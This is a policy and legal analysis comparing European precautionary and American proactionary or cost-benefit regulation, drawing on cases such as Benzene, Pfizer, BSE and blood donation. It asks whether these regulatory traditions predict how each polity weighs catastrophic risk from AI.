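# Precautionary and proactionary regulation in Europe and the United States, and attitudes to catastrophic AI risk

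## What the two regulatory traditions say, and what counts as a risk attitude

The precautionary principle holds that when a product or activity might do serious harm, scientific uncertainty about whether it will is no reason to delay preventing that harm. The European Parliament's briefing *The precautionary principle* dates the idea to the 1970s, and the European Union has had it in its treaties since 1992. The United States never adopted it as a general basis for regulation. Even so, Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, conclude that neither side is stricter across the board. They reject the conventional view, which they illustrate with a 1999 quotation from Pascal Lamy, then the European trade commissioner, that Americans allow a product if nobody has proven a risk, while Europeans refuse it if there is a chance of one.

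If Europe is more cautious than the United States about new technology in general, we would expect it to worry more about an AI catastrophe and do more to prevent one. In this report, the "tradition explanation" is the claim that a polity's long-standing way of regulating new technology predicts how it will weigh catastrophic risk from AI. Testing this claim requires clear definitions, because people use "precaution" for several different rules and also mean different things by a country's "attitude" to a risk.

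### The precautionary principle in its texts

The most widely accepted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is milder than its reputation, because the threat must be grave and the measure must be worth its cost, and the text doesn't specify how grave the threat must be or which measure to take. Robert Percival, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Precaution*, concludes that the principle rules out one bad argument for inaction but is not a decision rule. On his reading, it leaves the strictness of regulation to ordinary legislation.

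In January 1998, 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators met for three days at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, and produced a much stronger statement than the Rio Declaration. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces it (SEHN, the Science and Environmental Health Network, convened the meeting). The statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It omits Rio's conditions that the threat be "serious or irreversible" and the measures "cost-effective", and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. The participants also objected to risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis themselves, because they thought both give new products the benefit of the doubt. The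 statement is not binding, but critics of precaution quote it more readily than they quote Rio.

European law is closer to Rio. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012) gives precaution its constitutional standing in Europe. It provides that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" but does not define the term. The next paragraph of the article requires the Union to take account of scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action".

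The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) supplied the missing detail as non-binding guidance. Officials first identify a possible harmful effect, then commission a scientific evaluation as complete as the data allow. The principle applies only if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine, and even then whether to act is a political decision. The right response can be to do nothing, fund research or inform the public. Any measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures in similar cases, and officials must weigh its benefits and costs and review it as the science develops. The Commission does not aim for zero risk, though it accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, and it ranks public health above economic considerations.

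Under the Communication, officials should take due account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. This matters for catastrophic AI risk because specialists disagree widely about it. The fields the Communication names are the environment and human, animal and plant health, so applying it to AI extends it, although mass death would presumably count as harm to human health on any reading.

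Wiener and Rogers sort the many formulations (a Swedish philosopher, Per Sandin, had counted 19) into three versions:

- **Uncertainty does not justify inaction.** A regulator may act on incomplete evidence. Rio belongs here, and so does the starting point of the Commission's guidance. Wiener and Rogers find this version hard to dispute and not very informative, since every decision involves some uncertainty and the real question is which action to take.
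- **Uncertainty justifies action.** A regulator should act on incomplete evidence, as in the first sentence of the Wingspread statement. The difficulty they see is practical: if nobody knows what causes a harm, nobody knows which measure would prevent it.
- **The developer must prove safety.** The activity stays forbidden until its proponent shows that the risk is nil or acceptable. This can draw information out of the firm best placed to have it. With too high a standard of proof it can also keep useful products off the market, and Wiener and Rogers add that a regulation is itself a human activity, whose proponents could hardly prove it safe in advance.

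Lamy's remark describes a requirement that developers prove safety, which European law imposes only on certain classes of product, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, that need approval before sale. EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle* explains that for most other goods, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allows officials to reverse that burden case by case, but not as a general principle.

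All these formulations involve a choice between two errors. A false negative is a finding that something is safe when it later proves harmful, and a false positive is a finding of danger that later proves mistaken. An older argument for precaution was that false negatives lead to deaths while false positives only cost money. Wiener and Rogers reply that restrictions can also cause deaths, by blocking a safer substitute or delaying a useful drug. Their point is sound, but which error is worse in a given case still depends on the size of the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

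### The proactionary principle and American practice

Max More proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), which he drafted after an online summit of his Extropy Institute. More is a philosopher of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits. He starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and so places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. He argues that regulators should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, should count the opportunities it would forfeit, and should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. More prefers the common law, under which people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable those injuries were. He likens precaution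 to a court injunction that nobody had to argue for in court. A 2005 revision added that decision makers should set a date for revisiting each decision.

Much of More's attack is on a rule that few governments follow. His "alternative formulation" would ban every new technology that its makers cannot scientifically prove harmless, and no such ban appears in Rio, the treaty or the Communication. Percival likewise accuses other critics of attacking a straw man. More also demands proportionality and a count of the losses that restrictions cause, but the Commission's guidance had included both four years earlier. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove the case and what to do about harms that have not yet happened.

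His text leaves the second question unsettled for AI. It ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain ones above less certain ones, which would put an AI catastrophe low on the list. But it also ranks threats to human life above threats to other species, and irreversible effects above transient ones, which would put such a catastrophe near the top. A proactionary regulator who thought the catastrophe probable enough could restrict AI without abandoning the principle.

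In *The proactionary imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska turned More's rule into a political program. Their opening chapter presents the divide between precautionary and proactionary views as the defining ideological one of the century. David and Meredith, in *Book Review Symposium*, summarize the thesis as a shift in emphasis from protection to opportunity, with citizens holding a "right" to liberate science. Fuller gives the state a larger role than More, who relied on liability. He addressed *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014) to centre-left parties, and a published reply, *Who Should Govern the Welfare State 2.0?*, describes his model as using taxation to spread the gains from risky experiments across society. In *The Proactionary Principle*, an article with the same title as More's, Fuller also imagines volunteers contracting privately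 for experiments at sea that no mainstream institution would approve, on condition that all results become public.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, proposed a simpler idea that has caught on more in Washington. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that experiments with new technologies and business models should go ahead by default unless there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Other problems, he argued, can wait until they appear, and courts, insurers, competitors and changing social norms can handle most of them. His main argument is that if policy starts from worst-case scenarios, many of the best cases will not come about, and nobody will notice the loss. Unlike More, Thierer mostly sets a default and says little about how to rank one risk against another.

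No American regulator adopted the proactionary principle. American practice rests on cost-benefit analysis and liability after harm, both of which are older than More's text. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency could not regulate on conjecture and first had to demonstrate a "significant risk". This puts a burden of proof on the regulator, much as More would wish. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 directed agencies to use sound science and maximize net benefits, and Wiener and Rogers judge it similar in many ways to the Commission's Communication. Harms that regulation does not prevent are left to lawsuits. Lawyers call approval and testing before use *ex ante* control, and damages, recalls and fines after harm *ex post* control.

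American law does not leave everything to *ex post* control either. David Vogel (2003), in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, notes that the precautionary principle has no legal status in the country, but lists many statutes that work in a precautionary way. Food additives, color additives and veterinary drugs need approval before sale. A 1972 law requires manufacturers to prove that new pesticides are safe. A country can evidently apply the most demanding version of precaution to some products for decades while its officials decline to endorse the principle. The first reason The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution* gives for their reluctance is that there is no single precautionary principle, only many versions with different details.

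### Catastrophic AI risk and the three meanings of "attitude"

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The cause could be misuse, such as using a model to design a pathogen, or the system's own behavior. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, notes that many experts think a catastrophe is possible but cannot say with confidence how likely it is. The definition excludes biased hiring software, lost jobs and faked videos, so a government may legislate heavily on all of these without having a view about catastrophe.

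When people say that Europe or America "takes the risk seriously", they may have any of three things in mind:

- **Public fear** is what people tell pollsters about their worries.
- **Officials' stated belief** is what ministers, presidents and agencies say about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. They may say it sincerely, or to attract investment, or to win votes.
- **Legal strictness** is what developers must do or refrain from doing under the law. Comparisons of strictness between countries use the idea of relative precaution: which of two polities regulates a given risk earlier and more tightly.

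A region's regulations can differ from its officials' views of the risk, as they did in the dispute over bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that raises milk yields. The American Food and Drug Administration approved a synthetic version in 1993, while Europe banned it. Yet Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industrial affairs, said that same year that there was no ethical or health argument against BST. He attributed the decision to a political environment rooted in agricultural beliefs and traditions. Bangemann was only one commissioner, with an industrial brief, and other Europeans did raise health concerns, including about antibiotics in milk. Still, his statement shows that European officials did not all agree that BST was dangerous, despite the ban.

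Percival adds that strict laws can reflect past accidents as much as foresight. A country that waits for disasters may pass very severe laws after one, while a country that acted early may never need them.

### A worked example

A regulator's beliefs about a risk also don't logically determine what it permits. In an example with invented numbers, a developer wants to release a new system. If all goes well, society gains 100. If it goes badly, society loses 5,000 and gets none of the gain. Two regulators look at the same evidence, and each puts the chance of the loss at 1%.

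The first regulator uses cost-benefit analysis and permits anything with a positive expected value. The expected value here is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = +49, so it permits the release. The second demands proof that the chance of loss is below 0.5%. The developer cannot supply it because the best estimate is 1%, so the second regulator refuses the release, even though it holds the same belief about the risk as the first.

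If new evidence moves both estimates to 3%, the expected value becomes 97 − 150 = −53, and the first regulator refuses as well. It switches to refusing when the chance rises above about 1.96%, the point where 100 × (1 − *p*) equals 5,000 × *p*.

| Believed chance of the loss | Expected value | Cost-benefit regulator | Regulator who demands proof of less than 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | +69.4 | permits | refuses |
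| 1% | +49 | permits | refuses |
| 1.5% | +23.5 | permits | refuses |
| 3% | −53 | refuses | refuses |

Suppose the cost-benefit regulator puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.5% and the other regulator puts it at 0.6%. According to the table, the first allows the system and the second blocks it, even though the first thinks catastrophe is more than twice as likely. Anyone inferring the regulators' beliefs from their laws would wrongly conclude that the second was more worried. Principle 15 does not distinguish the two either, because the cost-benefit regulator never treats uncertainty as a reason not to act, and would block the system on an unproven estimate of 3%.

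A government that relies on lawsuits alone reveals even less about how it sees the risk. It makes no estimate before release, so its officials could believe the risk is 0.1% or 10% and the product would be permitted either way. Finding out what they think takes evidence from outside the rule, such as a published impact assessment that includes a probability, or testimony in which an official explains what estimate would have changed the decision.

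## The case that tradition predicts attitudes to AI

A government's history might show what its officials believe about a risk, even if its rules don't. *AI regulation tradeoffs* (Rajan, 2025) begins with a German businessman's view that European regulators are too scared of what could go wrong, while American regulators care more about the upside and hold off on regulating until they know the consequences. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor who once ran India's central bank, thinks AI fits this pattern.

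The claim that Europe is more precautionary than the United States predates AI policy, and Wiener (2003) collected several versions of it in *Whose Precaution After All?* to argue against them. Two senior attorneys at the European Commission, Ludwig Kraemer and Theofanis Christoforou, contrasted a Europe committed to precaution with a United States committed to risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Willett Kempton and Paul Craig, writing about climate change in 1993, argued that Europeans worried more about future generations and unforeseen risks, while Americans worried more about the cost of regulation and expected technology to solve later problems. An AI catastrophe would hit future generations hard and nobody can say how likely it is, so if this difference is general, it ought to appear in attitudes to catastrophic AI risk too.

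Besides a pattern in past cases, the tradition explanation needs a reason why a government's approach to regulating pesticides would carry over to software. Defenders of the explanation can point to court doctrine, existing agencies and procedures, political culture, and the way Europe and the United States each regulated the internet.

### Court doctrine

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew its authorization for four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The drugs also treated infections in people, and the Council feared that resistance would develop in livestock and spread to humans. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, challenged the ban with a good argument. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the evidence from Denmark, which had banned the drug first and where doctors weren't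 yet treating anyone with that class of antibiotic. The committee found no immediate risk to public health there and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban.

The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the Council's ban in September 2002. Olivier Segnana (2002) sets out the reasoning in the *German Law Journal*. The judges held that the EU institutions did not have to prove the risk was real or wait for people to fall ill. The scientific committee's job was to advise, and politicians had to decide how much risk society should accept. Politicians could depart from the committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The judges gave weight to the "virtually irreversible" nature of antibiotic resistance. But they also held that officials may not ban something on mere conjecture and must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment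 as the circumstances allow.

The U.S. Supreme Court had faced a similar problem in the Benzene case of 1980 and reached the opposite result. Benzene, an industrial chemical found in motor fuel, causes leukemia at high doses. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of harm at 10. Researchers had counted seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, when 1.4 were expected, but five of the seven who died had worked at a plant with recorded levels well over 100 parts per million. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA put the capital cost at about $266 million.

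Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of the Court, held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. OSHA had not tried to show this. Its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

OSHA's policy was as precautionary as anything the Council did in 1998. OSHA wanted to make industry prove safety, and the Supreme Court stopped it. The two judgments therefore show a difference in what courts allow, but they are not evidence that American regulators worried less than European ones.

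Both doctrines then spread to other risks. Wiener writes that the Benzene ruling and a 1983 guidebook from the National Academy of Sciences led American agencies to adopt scientific risk assessment widely, while European practice stayed more qualitative. The U.S. Department of Justice recounted a 1985 application of the Benzene test. Medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for workers exposed to dust in cottonseed oil mills, but the Labor Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. In Europe, Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, write that the principle began in environmental law and came to cover public health and consumer safety. In Pfizer, for example, the judges applied an environmental principle to a measure of agricultural policy.

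A European legislature that banned a class of frontier models on disputed forecasts could defend the ban under Pfizer by saying that experts disagreed, that the harm would be irreversible, and that politicians choose the acceptable level of risk. A developer would answer that a loss of control that has never happened is conjecture. Pfizer doesn't settle that argument, but the judges' deference to the institutions on complex science would favor the legislature.

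An American agency working under a statute like OSHA's would have a harder time, because it would need substantial evidence for its estimate of the risk. The Benzene opinion does not require a catastrophe to be more likely than not. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant, while one in a billion could not, so a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe would pass easily if the agency could support the figure. Researchers studying benzene could count deaths in factories, but an agency regulating frontier models would have no such count and would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

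The ruling also interprets only one statute. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes placed the burden of proof for toxic substances on those opposing a rule. Congress could do the same for AI. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust even though the agency had not weighed costs against benefits. American doctrine makes it harder for an agency to act on a speculative risk under an old law, but it is much less of an obstacle to Congress passing a new one.

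### Approval before sale and liability after harm

Governments tend to regulate a new product with the institutions they already have. If a country has testing bodies, safety standards and officials who review technical files, it can easily extend them to another product. European lawmakers did this when they modeled the AI Act largely on EU product-safety law. A country that relies more on lawsuits has fewer such bodies, and its lawmakers can assume that courts will deal with any harm.

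Rajan also argues that American authorities wait until an industry is large enough to matter, and by then it has the money and lobbyists to shape the rules. His example is cryptocurrency. European authorities step in while a new sector is still small, when established firms that feel threatened by it dominate the debate and push for heavy rules. As a result, the United States regulates "too little, too late" and Europe too much, too soon. In his account, each approach sustains itself, because regulating early keeps the new industry small and regulating late lets it grow strong enough to resist.

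He also suggests that the United States could take more chances because its government had more money to clean up afterwards, while the EU was fragmented and had to be careful. That may help explain the American attitude to financial innovation. It is a less convincing explanation of attitudes to an AI catastrophe, because no government could repair the damage with money.

None of this requires anyone to hold a particular belief about AI. Rajan's timing argument depends in large part on lobbying, and his only evidence of how Europeans feel is the businessman's remark about fear. The AI harms he lists are mostly ordinary ones, such as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, though he also mentions systems that could endanger human life.

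### Political culture

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, makes a more ambitious argument about how whole societies come to see a technology as safe or dangerous. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff 2005) compares how Britain, Germany and the United States dealt with abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and GM crops. She concludes that public responses to biotechnology belong to "robust and coherent political cultures" and do not vary unpredictably from issue to issue. She doesn't discuss AI, but if she is right, a country's response to it should resemble its response to biotechnology.

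In vitro fertilization is one of Jasanoff's examples. When she wrote, private American clinics largely decided for themselves which embryo tests to sell, and many advertised sex selection. Judges settled disputes over parenthood as they came up. Britain had created an authority in 1990 to license and monitor every clinic. In the same year, Germany banned surrogacy and required doctors to implant every embryo they created, up to three, so that most disputes over stored embryos could never arise. In her other cases too, Jasanoff sees Americans trying things first and leaving grievances to the courts, the British letting expert bodies judge case by case within a legal framework, and Germans writing strict rules in advance.

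These habits reflect what Jasanoff calls civic epistemology, defined in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which people expect the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (2022), she argues that experts must work in these accepted ways if the public is to broadly believe them.

Civic epistemology matters for catastrophic AI risk because much of the case for worrying rests on expert judgment. Suppose several hundred researchers sign a letter warning that AI could escape human control. On Jasanoff's account, Americans, who are used to rival experts arguing until one side wins, might treat the letter as one side's first argument. The British might wait for an official body to assess it, and Germans might ask which legal principle it engages. The same letter could therefore lead to different policies.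 But we can't predict from civic epistemology which public would be more frightened, because a trusted expert body can calm people as well as alarm them.

Another part of her argument bears more directly on what people believe. She thinks regulatory institutions help people classify a new thing as familiar and manageable or as unknown and perhaps intolerably risky. In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws were enough for biotechnology because the new methods extended old ones. A government that regarded AI as one more kind of software would similarly have little reason to think about loss of control.

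Jasanoff's theory doesn't easily explain stem cell policy. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, while Britain had the most permissive policy in Europe. Jasanoff explains the American policy as a way to hold together an electoral coalition that included opponents of abortion. She may well be right, but then coalition politics can override culture, and she gives no rule for predicting when it will. Her work also shows large differences within Europe. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of her book on the subject in Issues in Science and Technology, stresses them too. Since her theory separates Germany from Britain so sharply, it isn't obvious that it should predict a single European attitude to AI.

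### Internet policy

The internet is a closer precedent for AI than antibiotics or embryos, because many of the same companies, officials and legal arguments are involved. American policy toward it took shape in 1996 and 1997. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, protecting websites from most liability for what their users post and declaring a policy of keeping the internet market free of federal and state regulation. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called on the private sector to lead and on governments to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary regulation minimal, predictable and simple. Adam Thierer has long presented the framework as a model of permissionless innovation.

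European data protection law started from individual rights. The 1995 Data Protection Directive required organizations to have a legal ground for processing personal data and gave people the right to see and correct their data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights later made data protection a right in itself. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, companies must assess high-risk processing before they begin it, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

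Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, built these differences into a general account in *Digital Empires* (2023). She describes an American market-driven model, based on trust in companies and markets and a small role for government, and a European rights-driven model, in which government steers the digital economy to protect individuals and democracy. (Her third model, China's, is state-driven.) Applied to AI, her models predict early and demanding European law and a long period of American restraint. Bradford also argues that the market-driven model has been losing support, including in the United States.

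There are two problems with using this history to predict attitudes to catastrophe. First, a concern for rights is different from a fear of disaster. Second, Europe was not especially precautionary about the internet itself. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior approval for online services and gave hosting companies a conditional shield from liability. American internet policy did not simply rely on liability after harm either, since Section 230 removed much of that liability.

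### Four testable predictions

The mechanisms support different parts of the tradition explanation. Most of them concern law.

| Mechanism | Legal strictness | Perceived probability of catastrophe | Public fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court doctrine | Europe stricter | no prediction | no prediction |
| Approval and liability | Europe earlier and stricter | no prediction | no prediction |
| Political culture | Europe stricter, with large national differences | Europe probably higher, if its institutions class AI as unknown and dangerous | Europe probably higher |
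| Internet policy | Europe stricter on rights, unclear on catastrophe | no prediction | no prediction |

Only political culture gives much reason to expect Europeans to think a catastrophe more likely. If Europe turns out to have stricter law but no greater fear, court doctrine and existing institutions could account for the law without any difference in belief. With that in mind, the tradition explanation makes four predictions:

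1. Europe legislates on catastrophic AI risk earlier and more strictly than the United States. The comparison should cover only binding duties aimed at catastrophe. American state laws count, because they bind developers too.
2. European officials voice more concern. A speech in favor of regulation doesn't count unless the speaker gives catastrophe as a reason.
3. The European public is more afraid. Testing this takes surveys that put the same question about catastrophe to both publics at about the same time.
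4. The gap survives changes of government. A tradition that took decades to form should outlast an election. If a new president or a new Commission can reverse a polity's position within a year or two, the people in office explain more than the tradition does.

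## The case that politics and the particular risk matter more than tradition

The tradition explanation assumes that Europe has long been the more cautious side. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, thinks it has been so only since about 1990. According to his flip-flop hypothesis, American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter from about 1960 until then, and the two sides switched for political reasons. Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers and James Hammitt doubt that they switched. They think each side is cautious about some risks and relaxed about others, and that no national style explains which. If Vogel is right, a polity's attitude to AI could reverse within a couple of decades. If the other three are right, how a polity regulates food or pesticides, whether strictly or loosely, is poor evidence of its attitude to AI.

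### When America was the stricter side

In his 2012 book *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel finds that American rules between 1960 and 1990 were stricter, more comprehensive and more innovative than European ones. In a 2003 paper, he puts the end of this period in the mid-1980s and gives many examples from it. The United States required environmental impact assessments in 1969 and the European Community in 1985. American law committed carmakers to unleaded gasoline in 1970, 19 years before European law did. In 1971 Congress refused to pay for a supersonic airliner after campaigners warned about sonic booms and damage to the upper atmosphere, while Britain and France went on building theirs.

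The difference is clearest in medicines. In 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress made drug approval slower and more expensive. During the 1960s, nearly four times as many new medicines reached patients in Britain as in the United States. American government auditors tracked 14 significant new drugs and found that 13 had been available in Europe years before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them.

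Vogel also cites a 1983 study of where governments let companies build terminals for liquefied gas, which can explode. California's criteria would have ruled out the site that British authorities approved in Scotland. Under the British criteria, the Californian terminal could have been built in Los Angeles harbor, the first site suggested.

### Mad cow disease and the European turn

Vogel's book attributes the switch to changes in what the public demanded, what officeholders wanted, and the criteria governments used to judge risks. His 2003 paper gives a somewhat different list of causes for Europe, headed by a series of regulatory failures. The two lists are compatible because the failures moved public opinion.

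The worst failure was over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s, probably through feed containing the remains of sheep and other cattle, and had killed more than 160,000 animals by 1999. Britain banned such feed in 1988, but its government kept insisting that beef was safe to eat. Officials believed that BSE came from scrapie, a disease that British sheep had carried for over 200 years without making people ill. But Wiener and Rogers point out that scientists had never ruled out a link to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans.

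In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, probably from cattle with BSE. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef. It had previously accepted British assurances, on the advice of a veterinary committee chaired by a British scientist. About 100 Europeans had died by the time Vogel wrote, far fewer than people had feared, but the crisis badly damaged trust. Between 1996 and 1998 the share of Britons strongly opposed to genetically modified food rose from 29% to 40%, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification.

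France had its own scandals. Doctors gave hemophiliacs blood contaminated with HIV, and more than 1,000 of them died. Courts convicted three senior medical officials. The French government waited until 1996 to restrict asbestos severely, after seven other European countries had banned it. In Belgium, a scandal over dioxin in food brought down the government in 1999. Vogel reports that after these scandals, French ministers accepted nearly every recommendation from their new food safety agency so that nobody could again accuse them of endangering the public.

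Britain overcorrected in much the same way. In 1997 government scientists found that nerve tissue attached to the bones of cattle could carry BSE. The agriculture ministry estimated a 5% chance that this would cause one extra human case in the whole country in a year, or a risk of about one in a billion for each person. The government banned T-bone steaks and rib joints anyway, and kept the ban until 1999. Less than two years before they imposed the ban to prevent this negligible risk, British officials had been denying a real one. A scandal can explain such a quick change in a way that a national tradition can't.

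Green parties also entered government, in France in 1997 and in Belgium in 1999, helped by voting systems that give small parties seats. Britain and France, which had resisted strict European environmental rules through the 1980s, became much more willing to support them. In the United States, members of Congress from both parties voted for environmental laws until about 1990, but Republicans increasingly voted against them after that.

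Vogel's third cause, the criteria for judging risk, is the weakest. He argues that American agencies came to rely on cost-benefit analysis, which restrained them, while Europe wrote precaution into its treaties. The dates don't fit this account well. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to reviewers of both sides' books, points out that Presidents Carter and Reagan ordered such analysis at least a decade before the supposed switch. The EU adopted a similar procedure from 2001, when by Vogel's account it should have been moving the other way.

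The political explanations also have gaps. Wiener and Rogers ask why Reagan's government would have held back American environmental groups when Margaret Thatcher's and Helmut Kohl's did not hold back European ones. The United States also kept regulating. Wiener (2003), in *Convergence, Divergence, and Complexity in US and European Risk Regulation*, lists major American measures adopted every few years between 1984 and 2002, including a 1990 law on oil spills, a 2001 standard for arsenic in drinking water and a 2002 standard for diesel engines.

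### Precaution about different risks

Mad cow disease (BSE) is also the best evidence for the rival account, because the United States was stricter about it than Europe. The United States banned British cattle and some cattle products in July 1989, when it had no BSE cases of its own. It extended the restrictions to every country with confirmed cases in 1991 and to all of Europe in 1997. The EU did not ban British beef until 1996, and it began to lift the ban within three months.

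American regulators went further over blood. In August 1999 the FDA told blood banks to reject anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. It put the word "precautionary" in the measure's title and acknowledged that nobody had documented a case of the disease spreading through human blood. In 2001 it proposed a limit of three months in Britain or five years anywhere in Europe. The Red Cross expected to lose about 2% of donors under the first rule, and estimates of the loss under the second ranged from 5% to 8% of the national blood supply. New York City, which imported a quarter of its blood from Europe, faced a much worse shortage. Patients can die if there isn't enough blood during surgery, so the FDA was accepting a fairly certain danger to avoid a speculative one. France decided against a similar rule in 2000 because it was short of blood.

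Even here the record is mixed. Britain banned feeding cattle remains to cattle in 1988 and the EU did so in 1994, but the United States made its ban formal only in 1997. Over the same years the FDA, though strict about mad cow disease, allowed the growth hormones in beef that Europe had banned.

Wiener and Rogers considered five explanations for this kind of pattern. The one most favorable to governments is that each judged each risk on its merits. Banning British beef cost Americans little and would have cost Britain a lot, so different decisions could both have been sensible. But neither side published the analysis that would show this, and Wiener and Rogers found little evidence that any government had carefully weighed the risk of BSE in blood against the danger of a blood shortage.

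Vogel favors political pressure as the explanation. But a general change in the strength of environmental groups or green parties ought to affect policy on many risks together, so it can't explain why Americans became stricter about blood in the same decade that Europeans became stricter about food.

Public perceptions of risk explain particular cases better. People tend to fear what is unfamiliar, what resembles a recent disaster, and what a government they distrust calls safe. The memory of HIV may well have made the FDA nervous about blood. But France, which had the worst HIV scandal, was still less strict than the FDA about BSE in its blood supply. Surveys have also found that Europeans and Americans fear nuclear power about equally, though their policies on it differ.

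Protectionism is another possible explanation. Europe's hormone bans helped its small farmers against American competition, and some European officials admitted this. But protectionism doesn't explain rules on blood donors, speed limits or youth violence, where there is little or no trade to protect.

The fifth explanation, legal systems, is the most interesting for AI. A country with weak liability law has more need to regulate in advance. Nearly all American states shielded blood banks from liability, which may be why the FDA acted so early on blood. Wiener and Rogers also suggest that the United States resists endorsing precaution in treaties because American courts and citizen groups would probably enforce such a promise, whereas European governments could treat it as an aspiration. If so, European officials might endorse precaution more readily than American ones without being more worried.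 But the legal differences are broad and fairly stable, so they can't account for all the variation from one risk to the next.

Wiener and Rogers conclude that none of the five is enough to explain the pattern, though several together may help, and they allow that the pattern may be partly random. This conclusion follows from the cases, but it is little help in forecasting. A weakness of their paper is that they chose which cases to study, as Vogel had. A dozen examples of American strictness refute the claim that Europe is always stricter, but they can't show which side is stricter on average.

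### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to solve this problem by choosing cases at random. They collected 403 published lists of risks from 252 sources, most of them academic studies of how people perceive danger. After merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks in 18 categories, from crime and tobacco to workplace accidents, pollution and war. They then randomly drew 100 risks to study, without regard to category or importance.

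For each risk, the researchers gathered the main European and American rules from 1970 to 2004. American state laws counted if they were earlier or stricter than federal ones, and national laws counted on the European side. Each year, a risk scored +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if they were equal or the comparison was unclear. If Europe regulated a hazard at the start of 1980 and the United States matched it at the start of 1990, the risk would score +1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, for an average of 10/35, or about +0.29.

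Two members of the team, Denise Kall and Zheng Zhou, scored all 100 risks independently and then settled their differences by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3. The paper reports results both with and without weighting by confidence.

The average over all risks and years was +0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them. Neither differs from zero by more than chance could explain. The average moved slightly toward Europe after about 1990, but by 2004 Europe led by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five. The same rise would occur if three risks in 100 switched completely from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and the rest stayed the same.

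These averages conceal a good deal of variety:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 | includes 12 for which the team found no information on regulation |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 | |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 | |
| Moved toward European strictness | 21 | 9 from equal to Europe stricter, 7 from United States stricter to equal, 5 complete reversals |
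| Moved toward American strictness | 14 | 11 from equal to United States stricter, 2 from Europe stricter to equal, 1 complete reversal |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 | |

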